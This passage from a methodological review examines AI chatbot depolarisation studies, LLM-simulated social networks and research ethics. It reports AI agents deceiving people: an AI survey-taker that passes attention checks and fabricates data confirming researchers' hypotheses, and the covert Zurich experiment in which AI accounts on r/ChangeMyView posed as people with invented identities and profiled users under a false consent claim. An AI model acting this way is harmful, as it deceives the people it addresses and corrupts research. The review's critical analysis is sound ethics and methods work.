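A demand effect of 0.13 SD would be a more serious problem for smaller effects. In the study by Kim and colleagues, it would equal about 4 points on the thermometer gap, which is more than the published effect of the disagreeing ally. But everyone in that study talked about politics with a chatbot that represented a party, so demand would bias the comparison only if participants guessed which kind of chatbot the researchers expected to work best. Kim and colleagues also cite research in which treatment effects hardly changed when participants learned the purpose of the experiment.

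Participants could more easily guess what the researchers expected in the experiments by Lira Luttges and colleagues, where one group talked with a simulated Republican before rating Republicans and the other talked about pets. In the third study, participants also played a nonpartisan policy researcher, and some may have stayed in that role while giving their ratings. But the effect of 0.58 SD is much larger than a typical demand effect, and in the fourth study participants had to act on their choice to meet a real opponent.

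Even sincere answers can mislead if people give them minutes after a chat, while its best points are still fresh. Kim and colleagues therefore treat their immediate results as upper limits on any lasting change. Walter had participants describe a favourite holiday before they answered, but such a short break cannot reduce this problem much. Using a later survey that appears unrelated, or observing behaviour that participants do not associate with the study, reduces both this problem and insincere answers.

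### Ratings at the bottom of the scale

A feeling thermometer cannot go below 0, and this floor effect usually hides differences. A person who loathes the other party and a person who strongly dislikes it may both answer 0, so if a chatbot reduces someone's loathing to strong dislike, their rating may not change.

In the one-week follow-up by Lira Luttges and colleagues, many Democrats rated Republicans near 0, which may have hidden an effect. The researchers had planned to compare average ratings, adjusted for warmth before the chat. People who had talked with the simulated Republican were 1.03 points warmer than the control group, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise 16% of the time if there were no effect). The researchers then replaced each rating with its rank among all the ratings, and the chat group ranked 2.36 percentile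 points higher than the control group (p = 0.009).

The two tests can give different results that are both correct, because they measure different things. Suppose 40 out of 100 people answer 0, so they share a rank at about the 20th percentile. If one of them moves from 0 to 3, she passes the other 39 and reaches about the 40th percentile. Someone who moves from 70 to 80 might pass only two people. The second move counts for more than three times as much as the first in the average, but only a tenth as much in the ranks. A rank test is therefore better at detecting small changes among many people who give cold ratings, while a few large swings among warmer people can hide those changes in the average.

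The rank result needs some caution because the researchers chose this test, which adjusts for earlier warmth, after seeing how the ratings had bunched together. They had preregistered a comparison of averages as the main test and a rank test without that adjustment as a check. The paper describes the adjusted rank test as a deviation from the plan in one place and as preregistered in another.

Choosing a test afterwards raises the risk of a false positive, because researchers can keep trying tests until one gives a significant result. The choice was fairly narrow in this case. The p-value would stay below 0.05 even after a strict correction for five tests, and when Lira Luttges and colleagues reran their other comparisons with ranks, the conclusions did not change. But the planned test was still useful despite the bunching, since with 924 people a comparison of averages can be reliable even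 when ratings are lopsided. The rank result deserves more weight than a chance discovery but less than a registered test. A new study could make the rank test its main test from the start.

The evidence that the remaining warmth was concentrated among extreme partisans is weaker. The effect was statistically significant in the more extreme half, but that does not show it was larger there than in the other half. The registered test of whether the effect grew with extremity gave a p-value of 0.11.

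Floor effects can also make a null result uninformative. Kim and colleagues found no effect on support for partisan violence, but most participants had answered below 20 on a 100-point scale, so there was little support to reduce. Researchers can check for this in a pilot and choose questions that few participants answer near either end of the scale.

### People who disappear after assignment

Stray and colleagues analysed 9,386 of the 17,095 people who installed the browser extension for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. They left out anyone who removed the extension within a week or completed no survey. Even fewer people answered the later surveys.

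Departures bias the result if the treatment affects who leaves, as with the hostile members who quit the invented forum. Suppose a new feed drives away an extra 2% of the people who would have answered the last survey, and these people are 1.5 SD more polarised than average. Average polarisation among those who remain falls by about 0.03 SD, as much as the trial's entire effect.

Stray and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout between the groups, and the people who left resembled those who stayed. That makes a large bias unlikely, but the test could miss a small one. Only about 22% of the people who installed the extension answered the last survey, so an extra loss of 2% of them would be about 0.4% of everyone who installed it. Because the analysis compares changes over time, losing people who were hostile from the start should cause little bias. But losing people whom the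 new feed had made angrier would still make the result look better than it was.

Rules for excluding participants can create the same bias. In their last study, Lira Luttges and colleagues removed people who sent the chatbot no messages or switched browser tabs more than twice during the chat, among other reasons. The supplement describes a sample of about 1,280 people, split evenly between a chatbot that simulated a Republican and one that talked about pets. The final sample had 524 people in the first group and 580 in the second, so the exclusions seem to have removed about 18% and 10% of them, respectively. This may be because some Democrats did not want to talk with even a simulated Republican.

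The immediate effect of 9.75 points is much too large to result from this alone, and a supplementary analysis of 1,197 people gives a similar 9.43. But the one-week difference in average warmth would disappear if the additional people removed from the treated group had ended up about 10 points colder than the control group.

Where researchers cannot survey the people who left, they can calculate how different the missing people would have to be to overturn the result.

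### Many outcomes and pooled treatments

Stray and colleagues registered ten main outcomes and found significant effects on three: affective polarisation, user experience and time spent on the platforms. If the rankings had no effect and the ten outcomes were unrelated, three or more would pass the 5% threshold about 1% of the time. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain all three results, but it could explain one of them. The polarisation result had a p-value below 0.05, but a strict correction for ten outcomes would require one below 0.005.

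Researchers can also change which outcomes they treat as important. Kim and colleagues had registered willingness to discuss politics again as a main outcome, but treated it as secondary in the published paper. All three other chatbots reduced this willingness compared with the agreeing ally, by 0.2 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. A reader who looked only at the paper's main outcomes would get too favourable a picture.

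The same paper shows that a departure from the plan can be harmless. Kim and colleagues planned to test whether the effect of a chatbot's party depended on whether it agreed with the participant. Their published estimates imply that it did. Among agreeing chatbots, switching from ally to opponent narrowed the thermometer gap by 5.3 points, while among disagreeing chatbots it changed the gap by only 0.1 points. These effects differ by 5.4 points. The paper instead reports an unplanned comparison between chatbots that met participants' expectations and chatbots that defied them, which gives 2.7 points. This is the planned comparison divided by two, so the statistical evidence is equally strong.

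Pooling several treatments makes an estimate more precise but harder to interpret. The five feed rankings reduced affective polarisation by an average of 0.027 SD, and the average would be about the same if one ranking had an effect of 0.13 SD and the other four had none. Stray and colleagues planned the pooling in advance, so they did not choose it in response to a weak result. But their conclusion that bridging content can improve outcomes for society goes further than the pooled estimate supports, because one of the two rankings with individually significant effects only added news.

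Pooling treatments can also hide opposite effects. Suppose one ranking adds half a minute a day to the time people spend on a platform and another reduces it by half a minute. A company that saw only the average might conclude that neither made a difference. A trial should therefore report each treatment's result separately, even if the pooled result is the main one.

### Errors that come with AI

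Some survey participants may have an AI answer for them. In 2025 Sean Westwood built an AI agent that completed online surveys and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. It kept its answers consistent with an invented personality, and it could infer a researcher's hypothesis and produce data that confirmed it.

Survey responses from AI agents can bias a trial in either direction. Suppose AI agents supply 10% of the responses in each group. If they answer the same way in both groups, a true effect of 10 points appears as 9. If they guess the hypothesis and rate the other party 30 points higher in the treatment group, the measured effect is 3 points even if the chatbot has no effect on people.

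Checking for AI-generated answers has since become ordinary practice. In 2026, Lira Luttges and colleagues excluded submissions that the recruitment company Prolific had flagged as the work of a bot or language model. In another study they used simple tests, such as arithmetic and recognising an animal, which a capable AI can pass. A detector will miss some AI answers and wrongly flag some people, so researchers should report how many submissions it flagged in each group and whether the result changes when those submissions are excluded. Recruiting some participants in person, or from voter records, would be a stronger check.

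Language models also score conversations, and their instructions and inputs can partly determine the result. Lira Luttges and colleagues used a model to rate how far chatbots contradicted stereotypes. They instructed it to give the lowest score to any chatbot that represented no social group, so the cats-and-dogs chatbot was bound to score low. The model's input also included each chatbot's assigned role, which identified the group being rated. As a useful precaution, the researchers had the model score each quality separately so that a friendly tone would not influence the score for information.

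Older classifiers make similar mistakes. In the study by Kim and colleagues, Google's Perspective flagged between 2.6% and 4.6% of participants' messages as toxic, depending on the group. The researchers read the flagged messages and found that most were about sensitive subjects such as immigration or abortion. A treatment that led people to discuss those subjects more often could seem to make them ruder.

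Measurement errors usually shrink an effect if they are equally common in both groups, but they can create one if they are more common in one group. Suppose 10% of posts are hostile in both groups, and a classifier catches 80% of them in the control group but only 60% in the treatment group, where people have learned to phrase their insults more politely. The treatment then seems to cut hostility from 8% to 6%, although the true share of hostile posts is the same. To check for this, researchers should have people score a sample of posts from each group without knowing which group each post came from.

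A chatbot may also fail to deliver the intended treatment. Before their experiment, Kim and colleagues checked 100 simulated replies and judged that 97 clearly followed the instructions. But only 54% of participants assigned to the disagreeing ally thought it had mostly disagreed with them. When nearly half the participants do not notice a treatment, the experiment will usually underestimate its effect.

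Dropping those participants can bias the results. When Kim and colleagues did so as a check, they lost 46% of the disagreeing-ally group but only 3.5% of the agreeing-ally group. People who notice a polite disagreement may be more attentive or more easily annoyed than people who miss it, so the remaining groups were no longer comparable. The disagreeing chatbots were also instructed to correct the belief that each party is united and far from the other, so their effects may come partly from this information rather than from the disagreement. A pilot with real participants can reveal such problems in time to change the instructions.

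Finally, the AI may change before a line of research is complete. Lira Luttges and colleagues used GPT-4o in their first three studies and GPT-5.2-mini in the last two. They also rewrote the simulated opponent's instructions so that it would acknowledge what was reasonable in the other side's view, admit its own side's mistakes and bring up shared values when they fitted naturally. The effect on warmth was 0.58 SD in the third study and 0.46 SD in the last, which also used a shorter chat, so we cannot tell how much the model, the instructions or the length contributed to the difference. The later chatbot may also have been friendlier than a typical partisan, so its success is weaker evidence that an ordinary portrayal of an opponent is enough to increase warmth.

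The model tested in a study may be outdated by the time the paper is published. Walter tested GPT-4o in December 2024, and his paper is dated a year later. A newer model might persuade people more, or follow the same instructions differently, so the published result could overstate or understate the effect of current models. Researchers can publish their instructions and conversations, then repeat a small part of the experiment with a current model.

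### A checklist for reading a new study

1. **Comparison:** What did the control group do, and did its own attitudes change?
2. **Starting point:** Did the researchers measure attitudes before participants knew their group, and adjust for them?
3. **Timing and guessing:** How soon after the treatment did people answer, and could they tell which answer the researchers wanted?
4. **Room to move:** How many people were already at the end of the scale?
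5. **Missing people:** How many people did the researchers assign to each group, and how many did they analyse?
6. **Plan:** Do the main outcome and the statistical test match the registration?
7. **Pooling:** Does each treatment have its own result?
8. **Human answers:** How did the researchers check that people wrote the responses?
9. **Scoring:** If an AI scored the conversations, did people check a sample without knowing the groups?
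10. **The chatbot:** Which model and instructions did the researchers use, and did participants experience the treatment as intended?

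## What simulations with AI participants can show

Some researchers fill an artificial social network with language models that play its users, change one of the network's rules and see what happens. This is much cheaper than a trial in real forums, and it lets outsiders test changes that a real platform would not let them make.

### One round of a simulation

In the simulator built by Larooij and Törnberg, one user acts in each round:

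1. The program picks a user at random and gives the language model that user's persona, a description based on a real respondent to the American National Election Studies. It covers details such as age, income, religion and party, plus an occupation and hobbies that a language model has made up.
2. The model receives a feed of ten posts, five from accounts the user follows and five popular ones from strangers. It also has a choice of ten news headlines.
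3. The model reposts something or writes a post about one of the headlines. If it likes an author's posts, it can follow that author.
4. The program adds the new post, repost or tie to the network, which changes what other users see in later rounds.

After 10,000 rounds, which take several hours, the researchers measure the network. They then start again with a different rule.

Under the basic rules, the users divided by party, and a tenth of them had at least three quarters of all followers. Users with more partisan profiles also had slightly more followers. Larooij and Törnberg tried six changes:

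| Change | Division by party | Concentration of attention | Advantage of partisan users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers' posts in chronological order | No improvement | Much lower | Larger |
| Less space for heavily reposted posts | No clear change | Lower | No clear change |
| More posts from the other party | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| More posts that show empathy and reasoning | Slightly lower | Slightly higher | Much smaller |
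| Hidden follower and repost counts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Hidden biographies | Little change | Slightly higher | Little change |

Showing posts in chronological order cut the most popular user's following from 203 to 56 on average. When the feed contained more posts from the other party, users still engaged mostly with their own side. Favouring posts that showed empathy and reasoning helped most, raising the average E-I index from −0.84 to −0.74, though it concentrated attention on the few highest-scoring posts. One of the five runs under the basic rules also had an index of −0.74, so comparing a single run of each version could have missed the difference.

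Larooij and Törnberg call their explanation for the division, the loop between reposts and follows, a starting point for further research.

### How much depends on the persona

A later study with the same simulator, *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026), gives another reason for the division. The researchers removed political statements from the personas in stages and left the platform unchanged. The full personas described users as hating any group or politician that the survey respondent had rated at 10 or below on the feeling thermometer, and as loving any rated at 90 or above. The researchers removed these descriptions first, then the user's party, and finally their 2020 vote. Users kept their general ideology, such as "slightly liberal", and the issues they cared about.

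When the personas were complete, almost no AI participants followed a member of the other party. The share of cross-party ties rose most after the researchers had removed both the party and the love and hate statements from the personas. When they also removed the vote, the share approached the 21.5% that an earlier study had found among US legislators on Twitter.

Much of the division in the original simulation therefore seems to come from a few sentences in the personas. These sentences may also explain why the six changes had so little effect, since a model given a persona that hates the other side may ignore opposing posts wherever they appear. Michailidis and colleagues did not repeat all six tests with milder personas, so it is unclear whether the changes would work better with them.

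Making the personas milder made some results more realistic and others less so. With the full personas, the thermometer gap was 15 points larger than among the real survey respondents. Removing the love and hate statements corrected this but did not change who followed whom. By the time the researchers had removed enough for Democrats' ties to look realistic, the gap was too small. Michailidis and colleagues suspect that the problem is salience, because a survey records what someone thinks of a politician but not how often she thinks about him. She may rarely think about politics, but the model treats her political opinions as instructions for every round.

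The personas also stay the same throughout a run, so a user whose persona includes hatred of the other party's leader still has that persona at the end. This kind of simulation can therefore show whom users follow, but not whether they become less hostile.

### A simulation checked against a field experiment

*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of getting users to engage with reliable news, but did not measure hostility. GPT-4o-mini played all 13,835 simulated users, who saw 40 real Twitter posts in each of 20 rounds and could like, comment, repost or follow.

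| Change to the feed | Actions on news per round | Compared with a human experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | – |
| Two news posts added | 0.23 | Yes |
| Four news posts added | 0.36 | Yes |
| Two news posts added under celebrities' names | 0.35 | No |
| Two news posts added at or near the top | 1.62 | No |

The human benchmark was a single YouTube experiment, published by Yu and colleagues in 2024, in which people received more news recommendations. Engagement with news rose in both the experiment and the simulation, but by less in the simulation. News rose by 16.3 percentage points as a share of what the YouTube users watched, and by 6.6 and 11.0 points as a share of the simulated users' actions in two conditions. The YouTube users had received a larger increase in news, so Li and colleagues divided each effect by the increase in exposure. For each extra percentage point of news on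 offer, engagement rose by 1.36 points among people, and by 1.33 and 1.11 points in the two simulated conditions.

The score of 1.11 is closer to that of random clicking than to the human result. A program that clicked on posts at random would score 1, because its share of news clicks would rise exactly as fast as the share of news in its feed. The human score depends on how the increase in exposure is calculated. Yu and colleagues reported an increase of about 8.7 points, which would give a human score of 1.87. Li and colleagues recalculated the increase as 12.0 points from the original data, to match the way they measured the outcome.

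Putting news at the top of the feed had by far the largest effect, but the researchers had no human benchmark for it. In the unchanged feed, the first three of the 40 posts received 70% of all actions, and news in those positions did about as well as other posts. People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, whereas the model receives all 40 posts as one long text and may favour the beginning. The researchers therefore advise caution about the size of this effect.

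Simulating many users gives a precise estimate of how GPT-4o-mini behaves in this set-up, but it does not solve these problems, because adding more copies of the model does not make it behave more like people.

### Whether models change their minds as people do

A simulation of depolarisation also needs users whose opinions change realistically. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can simulate such users, using data from 341 people. Each person had rated statements about immigration or oil and fuel, seen other participants' ratings, and could then revise their own. The researchers gave 12 language models each person's demographic details and personality scores, then put the models through the same steps.

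The models' initial ratings correlated only weakly with those of the people they played (0.31 at best), and their changes of opinion matched even less well. Eleven of the 12 models followed other people's ratings more closely than the real participants had. When choosing whom to follow, most of the models that completed this step also picked people whose opinions were further from their own than the participants did. But in the study by Michailidis and colleagues, models with full partisan personas kept almost entirely to their own side. The direction of the error seems to depend on the persona, so researchers cannot apply one standard correction.

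Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, ran a similar test with six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each. When the models had to guess people's initial opinions from their personal details, they got both the initial and the final opinions wrong.

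When given people's real initial opinions, five of the six models showed no clear bias in their average prediction. Their predictions for individuals were still off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. Having the initial opinion also makes the task much easier, because many people don't change their minds after reading three comments. The simulated opinions changed more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts, and most models chose the neutral answer too often.

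The models' rankings of how convincing the comments were had almost no relation to the participants' rankings. The participants also disagreed with each other, so there was little pattern to predict. Even so, a researcher who asks a model to pick the most convincing message for a trial may do little better than choosing at random.

Errors can also build up over several rounds, which Pohl and colleagues call simulation drift, because from the second round on, each model starts from an opinion it has already got partly wrong. If models lean towards neutral answers, a simulated forum may seem to depolarise by itself. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) reports that simulated discussions often move towards consensus when real ones would stay in conflict, and *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) notes that models have difficulty reproducing toxic behaviour. An AI facilitator in such a forum would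 have little conflict to calm. Comparing the forum with a simulated one without a facilitator would reveal the drift, but not how the facilitator would cope with people who stay angry.

### Putting people among AI agents

Researchers can avoid simulating human reactions by putting real people into the artificial network. In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network* (Donkers and Ziegler, 2025), 122 people each spent ten minutes on a platform where 30 AI agents had been discussing basic income. Some participants saw emotional, confrontational posts, while others saw moderate posts that openly expressed doubts.

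People in the confrontational network rated the debate as more polarised than people in the moderate network did (4.46 compared with 3.35 on a five-point scale) and as more emotional (3.58 compared with 2.44). These ratings mainly confirm that people noticed the tone the researchers had chosen. People in the confrontational network also wrote fewer comments. Their opinions on basic income did not change significantly more than opinions in the moderate network, but with about 60 people in each group, the study was probably too small to detect an effect smaller than about half a standard deviation.

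Each participant had a separate copy of the network, so nobody's treatment could affect anyone else's answers. This design would suit a pilot of the AI facilitator, in which people would enter the same quarrel either with the facilitator or without it. However, the agents in this study wrote nothing while participants were present, so participants' comments got no replies. A pilot would need agents that reply, and participants would then see different discussions. The pilot also could not show how a calmer member affects the rest of a community.

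### Why agreement with a published experiment is weak evidence

Malvicini, Gajewska and colleagues (2026), in *A Natural Language Agentic Approach to Study Affective Polarization*, had AI Democrats and Republicans talk in pairs, following the design of Rossiter and Carlson's 2023 study of human participants. Afterwards, the Democratic agents rated Republicans about 6 points warmer, and the Republican agents rated Democrats about 1 point warmer. Rossiter and Carlson also found that such conversations increase warmth. The 2026 study was meant to demonstrate software, not to replicate the human study exactly, but a reader could easily take the similar results as a sign that the agents react as people do.

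The training data for the model, Gemini Flash 2.0, may have included the 2023 study or articles about it. If so, the model could give warmer ratings because that is the reported result of such experiments.

A correct prediction of an experiment's result is weaker evidence that a model simulates people well if the model may have read about the experiment. Suppose a model is equally likely to be a good or a bad simulator, and that a good one gets the direction of an effect right 90% of the time and a bad one 50% of the time. If the model gets the direction right, the probability that it is a good simulator rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 64%. But if a bad simulator gets the direction right 85% of the time because it has read about the experiment, the probability rises only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.85) = 51%.

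Researchers can check for memorisation by asking the model for the published result. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) did this for effect sizes, giving the model the paper's reference and main claim but no data. It treated answers within 0.05 SD of the published figure as a warning sign. A model whose answer falls outside this range may still have memorised the direction of the effect, which is often all that a simulation gets right.

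A safer test is to have the simulation predict the result of an experiment that has not yet taken place. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this with economic statistics, testing models' predictions before the figures are released. Li and colleagues recommend the same approach for social media. It would also address a weakness in their own comparison. GPT-4o-mini probably had not memorised the YouTube experiment's result, because the model came out before the experiment appeared in print, but the researchers knew the result when they chose how to compare the two studies.

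### What to use simulations for

Simulations are most useful for finding faults in a design before people encounter it. Before the facilitator trial, AI agents could write thousands of insults and false claims about each party. The researchers could then count how often the facilitator misquotes a survey and check whether it corrects one party more readily than the other. This tests what the facilitator writes, so the result does not depend on whether the agents change their minds as people would.

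Simulations can also show that a mechanism is possible, for example that reposts and follows can reinforce each other until a network splits. Michailidis and colleagues recommend checking which assumptions such a result depends on by removing parts of the personas one at a time, trying several models, and comparing the results with more than one human study. They cite research in which writing personas as prose instead of a bulleted list changed the agents' cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points.

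Simulations cannot yet show how large an effect would be on people. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) explains that training a model on ordinary user records can make it behave more like those users without teaching it how they respond to a change. To teach it that, the records should include past experiments and show who received which treatment, so researchers would have to experiment on people first. The effects researchers want to measure are also small compared with the simulations' errors. Deleting the love and hate statements changed the simulated thermometer gap by about 15 points, ten times the change among real users from the feed rankings that Stray and colleagues tested.

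## Consent, disclosure and who may decide to depolarise a community

Simulated users cannot stand in for real ones, so testing whether an AI agent calms a forum requires real people. In 2024 and 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested AI agents on a Reddit community without asking its members. According to the university, the wider project was about whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate.

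### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

r/ChangeMyView has almost four million users, who post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Authors who change their minds award the commenter a "delta", a public mark of credit. The forum bans undisclosed AI content.

From November 2024 to March 2025, the team posted AI-written replies there from accounts that appeared to belong to people. The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), says they randomly assigned each new post to one of three versions of the AI. The generic version received only the post. The personalised version also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the author's last 100 posts and comments. The third version included a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. The AI wrote 16 replies to each post, and a language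 model chose the best one in a knockout tournament. An account then published it after a delay of ten minutes to three hours. The researchers say one of them read every reply before it was published.

The model's instructions for inferring users' traits falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

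The AI also invented identities. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the archived comments and found that 43% claimed an identity or personal background. About three quarters cited outside sources, and 93% disagreed with or corrected the original poster, though the forum's rules require direct replies to challenge the post. A language model labelled the comments, and some of its categories were so broad that a comment could count as targeting someone's identity because it mentioned teenagers. The figures are therefore rough, but they still show that invented backgrounds were common.

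### How the moderators, the university and Reddit reacted

The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The moderators say the researchers later switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

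On 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, the researchers told the moderators about it. They apologised for breaking the ban on AI comments but said the importance of the subject justified it. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The university replied that it had formally warned the principal investigator, but that the risks were minimal and suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

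The moderators told the forum's members about the experiment on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. Within days the researchers decided not to publish. They took the draft offline and later issued a fuller apology. One of them wrote to a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats, according to The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025).

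It remained unclear who was responsible. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that, according to the university, the lead researcher left in September 2024 and only then began the study. Yet the draft cited the approval of the university's ethics committee. An advisory committee may offer little protection if researchers can disregard its advice, change the design and continue after leaving the institution.

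### How many comments, and how persuasive they were

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed an archive of 1,532 and do not explain the difference. A missing account may account for some of it, because the researchers used 34 accounts and the archive covers 33. The archive may also lack comments that were deleted or removed before it was made.

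The draft gives a third number, 1,061, which is how many posts the AI had replied to while the experiment was still running. The researchers then excluded posts that had since been deleted, which left 478. On these posts, 18% of the personalised replies, 17% of the generic ones and 9% of those in the third group earned a delta, compared with 3% of comments by ordinary users.

These figures probably make the AI look too persuasive. According to The Decoder, the accounts received 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, a rate of 7.7%. Some of those comments had little chance of earning a delta because Reddit had hidden the posts of 21 accounts within the first two weeks. But excluding 55% of the posts probably also raised the draft's success rate, because people who posted and found the replies useless or annoying may have deleted their posts without awarding a delta. The draft does not say whether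 the figure for ordinary users also excludes deleted posts.

The comparison with people was also not randomised. Human commenters chose which posts to answer, while the AI answered only posts that required no recent knowledge. The comparison between versions of the AI is more reliable, and it showed no statistically significant advantage for personalised replies over generic ones. Inferring people's ethnicity and politics, perhaps the most intrusive part of the experiment, therefore brought little or no measurable gain.

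### Why the results say little about depolarisation

Everyone who posts on r/ChangeMyView has asked for opposing arguments. They are probably more open to persuasion than the average partisan, and certainly more open than someone who joins a political forum to be among allies.

A delta also measures the wrong thing. It records that an author publicly reconsidered some part of a view on a forum where members are expected to acknowledge good arguments. It does not show whether the author still held the new view a week later or felt any warmer towards people who disagreed. Other experiments have found that opinions can change while hostility stays the same.

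The deltas also did not show which way opinions had moved. The AI argued against whatever the author believed, so it could earn a delta by making a moderate more extreme. Some of its comments argued that the "controlled demolition" conspiracy theory about 9/11 had some merit. Others were not about politics, such as one defending the seasoning of Costco's chicken.

The experiment did not randomly assign any posts to receive no AI replies, so it could not show how the replies affected the rest of a discussion. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, add that the researchers did not control for other bots on the forum. Some of the apparent persuasion may have been one AI giving a delta to another.

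### Whether such a test has to be secret

The researchers argued that "an unaware setting was necessary" because paid participants who know about a study do not behave like ordinary users, and because malicious actors would not announce themselves. Their argument is stronger for research on manipulation than on depolarisation. A forum owner who plans to install a labelled facilitator needs to know how members respond to a labelled one, and a secret trial would not show this.

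Secrecy may also make less difference to persuasion than the researchers assumed. In the shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a book with a chatbot's help. Even those who were warned that the chatbot would promote some products, and who saw a "Sponsored" label on them, chose sponsored books much more often than people who saw such books without active persuasion. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* cites a 2025 paper by Gallegos and colleagues titled "Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects". Neither result concerns hostility in a forum, and a label might still affect who takes part, since people seem less willing to join discussions that an AI facilitates.

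Disclosure may make an AI facilitator less effective, and the trial should measure any such loss. A team could tell one group of consenting participants in advance that they will talk with an AI, and tell another group only afterwards. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) used the second approach. Its participants knew they were in a study but learned only in a debriefing whether they had talked with a person or an AI.

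Undisclosed AI agents can do the most harm in communities whose members value talking to other people. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether r/ChangeMyView could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people. In The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), a moderator said he had valued the forum as "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas". Nobody seems to have measured how much trust the forum lost, but the method inherently risks such a loss, because members who are told about the experiment afterwards learn that any other account could be a bot. If researchers never tell them, they cannot withdraw their data.

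The damage can extend beyond the forum. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) argues that the experiment also wronged the marginalised groups that the AI impersonated, and other researchers who depend on public trust. Companies have used earlier scandals to justify restricting research on their platforms. The facilitator trial needs hundreds of forums to cooperate, so such damage is a practical problem as well as an ethical one.

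The moderators object to covert manipulation, but they told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approach them first. They also pointed out that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That method avoids experimenting on users, but it cannot show how an agent affects a live community.

### Individual consent and community consent

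The eight-week experiment on basic income shows that researchers can test hidden persuasion on people who have agreed to take part. Velez and colleagues told participants how long the study would last, what it paid and that they might encounter persuasive information. The team does not list the topic among these disclosures. They also received instant alerts about sensitive or unsafe conversations so they could respond. Review bodies at Yale and Columbia classed the study as exempt, a category for research that does not need full ethical review.

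This kind of consent is a reasonable compromise when each participant has a private assistant. People know the type of risk they are accepting, but not when the persuasion will come or what it will be about. Someone who would accept persuasion about taxes but not about abortion cannot consent to one without the other, so researchers should reserve this approach for subjects that few people would refuse.

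In an existing forum, individual consent does not cover everyone affected. Suppose 50 members of a forum of 1,000 agree to a trial, and the facilitator replies only to them. The other 950 still read its replies, and some will answer them. Jaidka and Ahmed therefore suggest that future guidelines may need to include community consultation as well as individual consent.

| Approach | What people know beforehand | What stays hidden | Who agrees |
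|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich experiment | Nothing | The study, the AI and the false identities | Nobody in the forum |
| Hackenburg and colleagues on expert persuaders | They are in a study | Whether their partner is an AI | Each participant |
| Velez and colleagues | They may encounter persuasion | The hidden instruction | Each participant |
| Community consultation | An AI may join, who runs it and why | At most details such as the exact start date | The moderators, and ideally the members |

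In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says researchers may do without prior consent only if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth the intrusion. They must also inform people as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Hurst adds that research in a community requires permission from whoever has authority over it, much as researchers ask a school's administration before they study its pupils. In her view, the Zurich study probably could not have been called low-risk, because its AI posed as a trauma therapist.

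Moderators may not speak for the members, even though they are the obvious people to ask, because they are usually volunteers whom the members did not elect. A vote would give the decision more legitimacy, but a simple majority can let one party decide for the other. In a forum of 60 Democrats and 40 Republicans, a facilitator could be approved with 60% of the vote even if every Republican opposed it. Requiring a majority in each party would prevent this, but it would also give either party a veto.

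For the facilitator trial, the researchers could ask moderators for permission before assigning any forum, then announce the plan and give members two weeks to object or vote. They would disclose who pays for the trial, what the facilitator is meant to do and that some forums will not receive it. Members could block its replies to them and keep their own posts out of the data. They could not avoid reading its replies to others without leaving the thread, so the forum as a whole has to agree.

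At the end, the researchers would explain the results to every forum and offer another chance to withdraw. They would have to respect any withdrawals and report the number in each arm, because withdrawals can bias the findings just as other departures can.

### Platform rules and laws

Reddit users must follow both the site's rules and those of each community, so a covert AI trial is a violation wherever a community bans undisclosed AI. The moderators also accused the Zurich team of breaking Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation. After the incident, Reddit said it had refined its automated detection tools, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

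Companies that supply models set their own conditions for using them. Jaidka and Ahmed cite OpenAI's usage policies of January 2025, which restrict false online engagement and require disclosure when people are interacting with an automated system. A team that runs a model with downloadable weights on its own server is not bound by those policies, but it must still follow the forum's.

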